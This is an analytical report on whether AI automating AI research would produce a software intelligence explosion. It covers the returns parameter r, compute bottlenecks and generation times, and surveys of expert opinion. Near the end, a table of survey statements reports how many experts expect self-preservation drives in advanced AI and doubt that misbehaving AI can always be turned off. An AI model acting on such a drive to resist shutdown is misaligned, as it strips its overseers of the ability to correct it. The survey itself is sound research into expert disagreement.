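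The returns parameter r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as good. To double A once, researchers must multiply the total effort by 2^(1/r). In the example, r is about 0.63 if each doubling of A requires tripling the papers, and about 1.7 if it requires increasing them by half.

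The general result takes only a few more lines. Call the research done so far S and the labour available now L, so that S grows at the percentage rate L/S. A grows r times as fast in percentage terms. Because S is proportional to A^(1/r),

growth rate of A = c × L / A^(1/r)

where c is a constant. The division by A^(1/r) represents ideas getting harder to find. With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, L is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

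Progress therefore accelerates only if r exceeds 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings (months) | Ten doublings, about 1,000-fold | Endless series of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6.0 | 40 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 75 months | 110 months |
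| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 120 months | No finite total |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12, 14.3, 17.0 | 295 months | No finite total |

Physical limits would stop the series early. No program can get unlimited work out of a fixed set of chips, so r must fall to zero as software approaches the best possible. Nobody knows how far current software is from that limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the distance by asking various people to guess. In an online comment, one of the two researchers called such estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that their range should have been much wider.

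Progress can also be fast when r is below 1, because the starting pace can matter more in the first few years than whether progress is accelerating. Forethought works out a case with an r of 0.7 in which the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about 30-fold within a year. With an r of 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the same improvement takes almost three years.

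### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over any research by dividing the growth of software quality by the growth of human research effort. Forethought took several such estimates from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, the median estimate of r was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). The computing power needed for a given result in that area has halved about every nine months. The central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

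These figures leave out much of what developers gain from post-training, and they count only more efficient ways of doing old tasks, not new abilities. Forethought thought each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two, giving a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, whereas the model holds the supply fixed. All these adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range allows for either runaway growth or a slowdown. Forethought still considered an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant and nobody intervened.

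A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), estimates r at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), very close to the threshold. It focuses on the computing power needed to run a model, which determines how many automated researchers a company can have, while most earlier estimates concern the computing power needed to train one. At 1.07, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the last, which is hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

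Most of the uncertainty about r comes from its numerator, the growth rate of software efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort has roughly tripled each year. If software efficiency also triples each year, as one estimate cited in the paper suggests, r is 1. Another estimate, which covers all stages of development, puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, which gives an r of 2.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for everything else together.

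Ho and Whitfill say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. The people who produce the estimates don't necessarily accept the conclusion that others draw from them. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on the Epoch figures that Forethought used. According to the description of their podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they find an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to end up doubling every year or two.

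### Experiments that need more chips

The feedback model assumes that twice as many automated researchers do twice as much research. But they also need chips for experiments, and if a hundred of them already share one cluster, adding a hundred more may mostly make them all wait longer to use it.

Economists often represent this with a formula for research output, R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is computing power for experiments, L is labour, and both start at 1. If ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can add. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the economists' objection with a ρ of −0.2, at which even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With that ρ, the equal-weight formula above gives ten times the output for a thousand times the labour, and 20 times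 the output for a hundred thousand times the labour. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster would speed up progress 50-fold, which is more than the tenfold increase this formula gives.

A ceiling of this kind rules out endless acceleration, because research output levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find. It still allows a burst of very fast progress. If software currently doubles in quality every six months, a 30-fold speed-up would cut that to about six days at first. The objection supports a prediction of slow progress only if the bottleneck is much stronger. With a ρ of −1, for example, unlimited labour only doubles research output.

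Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they could check how strongly the companies shifted towards it. They express the result as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour can readily replace computing power when σ is above 1, but a shortage of computing power limits progress when σ is below 1. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that the bottleneck does not prevent an intelligence explosion.

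They then repeated the analysis assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current model. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimate was now −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 annual observations support opposite conclusions, depending on the assumed size of an experiment.

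Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance. An Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments that year and only 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap is too large to ignore.

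Other replies don't depend on these data. One is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments. If a laboratory's software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind, so experiments keep pace with researchers. Whitfill and Wu explain that this may not help with the largest experiments, because if the laboratory uses the efficiency gain to train a more capable model on all its chips, a full-scale trial still occupies all of them.

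Forethought replies that researchers can often learn what they need from small trials. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs beforehand and stop unpromising runs early. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, adds that as companies acquired more chips, they also trained larger models, so the number of experiments they could run at nearly full size did not increase. Growth in the number of such experiments therefore can't explain past software progress.

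Davidson nevertheless lowers his estimate of r for a world with fixed hardware. Each increase in hardware scale may have given researchers new easy discoveries that only work at that scale, and these would run out if hardware stopped growing. Some evidence supports this concern. Tadepalli reports an analysis in which software became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700. The remaining improvement is about 9% a year. If only that part continued while research effort tripled every year, r would be about 0.08, and progress would practically stop.

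That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because researchers could still look for better algorithms at the largest scale already available. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that while companies' hardware was growing, they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on fixed hardware. Such algorithms may be rare, or nobody may have searched for them seriously. Historical data cannot distinguish these possibilities, and much of the disagreement about speed depends on which is right.

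Hardware would probably not stay fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI could also help design better ones. Forethought therefore thinks the fixed-hardware calculation understates the chance of an explosion. But factories and power stations take time to build, so this feedback loop is slower than one that relies only on software.

### Research that people still have to do

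The calculations so far assume that AI can do every part of the research. Tadepalli models the earlier period, when some tasks still need people. He rejects the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs rapid progress in both efficiency (the work AI gets done per chip) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

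The remaining human tasks slow research less if more work on other tasks can make up for them. Suppose that AI does 90% of the tasks and has unlimited chips. If research requires every task in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold, because people can put all their time into the remaining tenth. Tadepalli assumes moderate substitution between tasks, and his formula gives a ceiling of about 370-fold. Two people who agree that AI does 90% of the work could therefore still expect very different speedups.

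Tadepalli uses AI time horizons to estimate how fast the human share of research work is shrinking. An AI's time horizon, as he uses it, is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every four months since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. On his central figures, capability is improving more than fast enough for an explosion, and efficiency is the likely bottleneck. However, the 60% estimate is based on 96 tasks that METR timed, which may not resemble the work of a frontier AI company.

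Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could speed one up.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether more capable models are already raising research productivity fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and calculate that each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at the company reported that using Claude made them about four times as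 productive, or 9% more productive per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. But they think each point is becoming more valuable, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest models. Their result is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in the period it covers, but only weak evidence about the next few years.

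### How short a generation can get

The feedback model also assumes that improvement is continuous, with every discovery immediately making all the automated researchers more productive. In practice, companies improve AI in steps. Ord calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the *generation time*, and shows that it decisively affects the most extreme forecasts.

In the continuous model, any constant r above 1 leads to infinite quality by a fixed date. Ord proves that in a process with separate steps this can only happen if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and does so fast enough. Otherwise only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so quality stays finite. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity, equal to 2 − 1/r in the notation here. Both have their threshold at 1.)

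Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get close to zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model within seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes the model capable. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. He thinks it plausible that automation would first shorten generation times and speed up growth, until generation times reached a minimum. AI would then improve at a fast but steady exponential rate before levelling off.

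Forethought is more optimistic than Ord about shortening the loop. If researchers make training 30 times as efficient, a company can use part of the gain to finish a run in a third of the time and the rest to train a model ten times as large. A two-month run would then take 20 days. Repeating this could in principle bring training time close to zero, so Forethought expects training to delay an explosion but not prevent it. Forethought and Ord disagree less than it seems, because Forethought also expects physical limits to end the process. Ord notes that running the human course of research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year, and he does not argue that progress would be slow.

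Ord also gives reasons to distrust precise forecasts. He points out that a model in which A means efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He also shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Tadepalli's 1.07 is very near the threshold, where small measurement errors lead to opposite predictions.

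### Who has evidence on each input

| Input | What it determines | Who has the best evidence | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter r | Whether doublings get shorter or longer | Economists of research and people who measure software progress | Reliable figures for the computing power used to train recent models |
| Dependence on computing power | How much extra labour can add | Research managers and engineers at frontier AI companies | Trials that vary staff and chips separately |
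| Share of research automated | How much work still waits for people | Staff who use AI in research, and evaluators such as METR | Task-by-task records from the companies |
| Training time | How many generations fit into a year | Engineers who train large models | Current generation times and how far they could fall |

An economist who has never trained a model may know more about r than an engineer who has trained dozens. The engineer sees how hard the latest improvement was, but r depends on how results have grown with effort over many years and across many teams. The economist, however, needs data that the companies mostly keep private. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much computing power the companies use to run AI for their own research.

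Research managers decide every week whether a project needs more people or more chips, so they probably have the best sense of the computing-power bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would still be opinions, from people with no experience of managing a hundred thousand automated researchers, but they would be better than the data Whitfill and Wu had to use. The companies could also randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power, which would be more informative but much more expensive.

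Outsiders get little detail on the share of research AI has automated. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only aggregate shares. Knowing how language models work helps most with estimating another input, training time. An engineer can tell which stages must run in sequence, which can run in parallel, and what a company would lose by shortening them. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would give outsiders some of this knowledge.

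### The same mechanics and opposite forecasts

Two hypothetical engineers agree completely about how language models work. Both know that models usually run with fixed weights and that reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer. Both also expect AI to do all the research soon and the first doubling of software quality to take 12 months. One thinks that small experiments are a good guide to large ones and that many efficient algorithms remain undiscovered, and so chooses an r of 2. The other thinks that past discoveries depended on a growing supply of chips, and so chooses 0.8. The first engineer expects a thousandfold improvement in 40 months, while the second expects it to take almost 25 years.

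Both values lie well inside Tadepalli's interval, so neither engineer is contradicting the data. They disagree about algorithms that nobody has found yet.

How models work does constrain the engineers' forecasts in other ways. It determines how many copies of a model a set of chips can run, and knowing how results change with scale can show which small experiments are misleading. It also limits how fast the last stages can go. In the optimist's forecast, with an r of 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the tenth doubling would take 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours. If both engineers learn that a new generation takes at least a month and can at most double software quality, the optimist still expects a thousandfold improvement in about 40 months, but a millionfold improvement now takes 50 months instead of 41. The sceptic's forecast does not change, because every doubling in it already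 takes at least a year.

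## Surveys that compare groups of experts

Real researchers are divided in much the same way as the two invented engineers, who agreed about language models but disagreed about r. Nearly everyone who publishes at a leading AI conference can explain how a neural network learns, so if they still give very different answers about an intelligence explosion, ignorance of the basics can't be the main reason.

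### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It contacted about 18,500 researchers, offered them $50 each to take part, and received answers from 15%. To keep the survey short, it put most questions to a random subset of respondents, so only about 300 answered the ones on an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported the results, first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) and then in revised form in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025).

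In the main question, respondents read an argument that "if AI systems do nearly all research and development", better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". In less than five years, according to the argument, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times as fast). Respondents rated how likely they found the argument "to be broadly correct", choosing from five bands between "quite unlikely" and "quite likely".

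Respondents were also asked how likely two developments would be at fixed times after the arrival of human-level AI, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first was a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress worldwide, and the second was AI that is vastly better than humans in all professions.

| Question | Answers in 2023 | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
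|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 299 | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress 2 years after human-level AI | 298 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress 30 years after | 297 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after | 281 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after | 282 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In all three years, a majority said the argument had about an even chance or better of being correct, but no more than half called it likely, since the median answer fell in the middle band. (The journal's chart pairs "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%, apparently by mistake, but this doesn't affect the middle band.) Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought it had a substantial chance of happening.

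The main question combines feedback with speed, so a researcher who expects AI to make progress five times faster would have to reject the argument, just as someone who expects no acceleration would. The question also covers technology in general, so a respondent might expect AI to improve explosively but still reject the argument because factories and clinical trials would slow progress elsewhere.

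The questions separate the explosion from the arrival of human-level AI, because respondents had to assume that such AI already existed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, but none of their median answers about the explosion changed.

The comparison with 2016 is even more relevant to technical understanding, because the transformer did not exist until 2017 and nobody in the first survey could have known how today's language models work. By October 2023, ChatGPT had been out for almost a year and the field knew far more about these models, yet the typical answer about an explosion was almost the same. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that learning how language models work pushes researchers strongly in one direction. The evidence is weak because the surveys had different respondents, the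 answer bands were wide, and a median can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs, taken one at a time. On average, respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most, and that less effort by researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If they are right, a sudden supply of automated researchers would speed up AI relatively little. But individual answers varied widely, and many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

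These results are now dated. The same researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable mathematical theorems by 2045, but AI was proving famous conjectures by 2026. Events have not tested their views on an intelligence explosion in the same way, but many of them may have changed their minds since.

### Seniority and prior thought

If deeper understanding changes beliefs, experienced researchers might answer differently from newcomers. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor number of citations significantly predicted when respondents expected human-level AI to arrive, but they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people and could have missed a moderate difference. Where respondents had studied did predict their forecasts. In a much larger comparison, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

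None of the published breakdowns covers the questions about an intelligence explosion. The breakdowns by seniority and prior thought concern how good or bad advanced AI will be for humanity. Of the people who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues point out that worry may lead people to think more about the subject. Participants with at least 20 years in their field were slightly less pessimistic, with 48% giving such an outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants.

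When Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This explanation fits the researchers themselves badly, because 38% of these technically trained people in the full survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The wording of a question could affect researchers' forecasts more than anything they knew. When asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, respondents gave an aggregate answer of 17 years. When asked for the probability of its arrival by given years, they gave answers that implied 34 years, twice as long.

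### Doubts about scaling current methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a survey for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. Of all respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

That comes close to mechanistic pessimism, but it is a view about arrival. Like LeCun's argument, it leaves open whether today's methods could help find better ones. The phrase "current approaches" was also vague in early 2025, when developers were just beginning to train models to reason at length. Some respondents might have counted such training as part of current approaches, and others as what those approaches lacked.

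Most people with technical training in the survey had doubts about scaling, so such doubt is not a sign of ignorance. The survey cannot show that their training caused it.

### Four professions, similar forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) lets researchers compare different kinds of expert directly. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys and the 339 experts who answered at least one.

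| Group | Experts | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, and 10 are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI |
| Industry experts | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy experts | 119 | Most work at think tanks and institutes such as RAND and Brookings |

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public. Experts typically spend 44 minutes on each survey and receive about $167 for it, plus prizes for accuracy.

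Murphy and colleagues compared four professions on 14 questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster or slower AI progress. Many questions asked about more than one year, and many asked for a cautious, a middle and a high estimate, which made 68 forecasts. The four professions form six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. The researchers made each comparison with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks both groups' answers together and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher.

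Murphy and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. At the 5% threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20. They call the result "similar to what you would expect from chance" and say that it casts doubt on the popular view that economists are sceptical and company staff are optimistic.

Whether 32 is similar to 20 depends on how the comparisons are related. If they were all independent and the professions did not differ, 32 or more significant results would occur in only about one in a hundred surveys. But the comparisons are not independent, because the same people made all the forecasts. An economist who expects many robotaxis in 2027 probably also expects many in 2030, and people with a high middle estimate usually have a high upper estimate too. The pairs of professions also overlap, so if the policy experts in the sample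 happen to be unusually enthusiastic about robotaxis, they may differ from all three other groups at once.

Related tests tend to reach or miss significance together, which makes unusually high and low totals more common. In the extreme case where all the forecasts for one question rose and fell together, there would be only 84 independent comparisons, each counted about five times. Chance would still produce an average of 20 significant results, but would produce 32 or more in about one survey in eight. The 12 extra results could therefore reflect a few real differences between professions, or none.

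A comparison without a significant result doesn't show that two groups agree, because the groups are small. If a random expert is paired with a random member of the public, the expert predicts faster progress about 58% of the time. With 76 people in each group, a single test would detect a gap of this size only about 40% of the time. Small groups matter less when many comparisons are considered together. If gaps this large were normal between professions, about 40% of the 408 tests should have been significant, but only 8% were.

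LEAP is therefore good evidence against large, consistent differences between these professions on these questions, but it does not rule out small differences, or large ones on one or two subjects. Murphy and colleagues found more differences when they used the same kind of test to compare all the experts with the superforecasters. The two groups differed significantly on about 31% of forecasts, usually because the superforecasters expected less progress.

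The groups' forecasts are similar even though individual experts disagree. On the questions that let experts express uncertainty, disagreement between individuals accounts for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. For example, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Knowing an expert's profession helps very little in predicting whether their forecast was high or low.

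### From profession to knowledge

Nobody tested how well the panellists understood language models, and their professions are only a rough guide. Some economists on the panel study AI for a living, and a computer scientist may have spent a career on problems that have little to do with language models.

Because profession is a rough measure of how well someone understands language models, comparing professions would understate any real effect of that understanding. Suppose that understanding how language models work raises a person's forecast by 20 percentage points, and that 80% of computer scientists and 40% of economists have that understanding. The average forecasts of the two professions would then differ by only eight points, which LEAP could easily fail to detect.

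The industry group is a particularly poor stand-in for people inside frontier AI companies. Only 20 of its 76 members work at the five leading companies that Murphy and colleagues name, and one of those companies, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. Even if these 20 had very different views from everyone else, the other 56 would largely mask the difference in a comparison of whole groups.

Staff at the leading AI laboratories were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among those who did not respond. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the laboratory staff who answered when calculating their headline forecasts, which hardly changed the results. They did not reweight the 408 tests. Reweighting also can't correct for the missing staff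 if their views differ from those of colleagues who answered.

The panel also overrepresented people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They made up 28% of respondents, compared with 14% of those invited, under a deliberately broad definition that included anyone working on AI safety. Correcting for this did not meaningfully change the panel's overall forecasts either.

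A bigger limitation for this subject is that none of the 14 questions was about how much faster AI research would become if AI did it. They covered topics such as robotaxis, electricity, investment, AI companions, drug discovery, mathematics and the use of AI at work. Knowing how language models work helps little in predicting how quickly American cities will license robotaxis, so there is no reason to expect computer scientists' forecasts on that question to differ from those of other groups.

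Members of the public predicted less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. Experts therefore tend to expect somewhat faster progress. But economists and policy experts gave forecasts much like those of computer scientists, so knowledge of how language models work probably doesn't explain this difference. Members of all four professions follow AI closely and have spent years reading research, and either habit could explain it.

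### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

The LEAP question closest to an intelligence explosion describes three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant but does not transform society. The moderate scenario lies in between. In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance.

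Murphy and colleagues had instead asked the panellists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. They did this because the institute pays prizes for accuracy, so every question needs an answer that somebody can eventually look up. No official statistic records whether AI progress has been rapid, but a vote of the panel in 2030 will provide an answer.

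But the share of votes an expert predicts for a scenario can differ from the probability they give it. Suppose one expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance and that the panel will be unanimous about whatever happens. The expected share of votes for rapid progress is then 23%, so that expert might write 23. They might also write 0, because a unanimous vote for some other scenario is the most likely result. Another expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, and so also writes 23 despite giving rapid progress no chance. We cannot tell from the 23% figure which of these beliefs the panellists held.

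Critics pointed this out online within days. They also objected that the institute had left out the words about the best match. A panellist may choose the rapid scenario in 2030 because it is the closest of the three, even if AI has written no great novels and cured no cancers. The institute accepted both corrections but maintained that the report's main findings were unaffected. By 25 November its summary stated that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

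For the comparison of professions this is largely true, because all four groups answered the same odd question. The correction matters more for Murphy and colleagues' claim that experts expect slower progress than the heads of frontier AI companies. They cited the 23% as evidence, but an expected share of votes can't be compared directly with a chief executive's forecast. Answers to their other questions still suggest that experts expect slower progress. The public gave the rapid scenario 26%, despite being more cautious than the experts on most questions, and the correction makes that result hard to interpret too.

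Even a genuine 23% probability of the rapid scenario would not have been the probability of an intelligence explosion. AI could reach that scenario through steady improvement, without speeding up AI research. And someone who expects an explosion to begin in 2033 and last six months would have good reason to expect most panellists to vote for slow or moderate progress in 2030.

### Questions closer to an explosion

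In its fourth survey, in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set out to ask about AI accelerating its own development. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* highlights forecasts of scores on hard programming problems, the hiring of junior staff, the value of technology companies per employee, and the capacity of data centres. All of these might change during an intelligence explosion, but also without one. For example, a company can become more valuable per employee because it sells more, and data centres can grow because investors are enthusiastic.

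The eighth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was again about when AGI will arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all. Here too, the experts were forecasting the panel's opinion, and their forecasts don't cover what would happen afterwards.

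The missing question is how much faster progress would become once AI could do the research. METR (2025), which ran a pilot study on this with the institute, reports that some people think the acceleration would transform the economy, while others doubt its effects would be so dramatic. These two groups could still agree completely about what AI will be able to do and when.

Experts on the economy seem to disagree in this way. Karger and Kuusela (2026) collected forecasts of AI's economic effects and estimated that most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. If AI research resembles the wider economy in this respect, surveys about dates and benchmarks don't measure the main disagreement. LEAP could test this by asking all four professions to estimate how long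 the next few doublings of software quality would take if AI did every part of AI research on a fixed set of chips.

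## Studies that measure technical knowledge against belief

A more direct approach than sorting experts by profession, as LEAP did, is to question the same people about both their knowledge and their beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did this with 111 AI experts, before joining Douglas and Krueger to interview researchers about intelligence explosions. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.)

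### What the survey measured

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Such a system could presumably do AI research, so this definition is close to the premise of an intelligence explosion. However, the survey had no question about what would happen after AGI was built.

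Participants rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Term | Meaning | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
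| Markov random fields | A model of many uncertain quantities, each directly dependent only on its neighbours | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% |
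| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

These are self-ratings that nobody checked with a test. Almost everyone knew the first two terms, so familiarity with those can't explain differences in belief. None of the eight terms is specific to language models. Empirical risk minimisation comes closest, because pre-training is an example of it, but an engineer could train a language model without knowing the term.

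Participants also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
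| Existing machine learning (ML) paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
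| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

### A weak link between technical familiarity and distance

In the result that comes closest to connecting technical knowledge with a forecast, experts who were more familiar with Markov random fields were more likely to agree that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (r = 0.28, p = 0.011). The two measures have about 8% of their variation in common (the square of the correlation). The p-value implies that about 80 people answered both questions, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.07 and 0.47.

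The correlation is one of 12 in the same chart, which compares this statement with the other eight, with three of the terms and with how soon people wanted AGI. The Bonferroni correction allows for chance findings among many comparisons by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, the threshold is about 0.004, which the correlation does not meet. This is a strict standard, and the correlation would pass if we counted only the three tests in the chart that involve knowledge. But Field produced more than 15 such charts, so counting only three tests is lenient.

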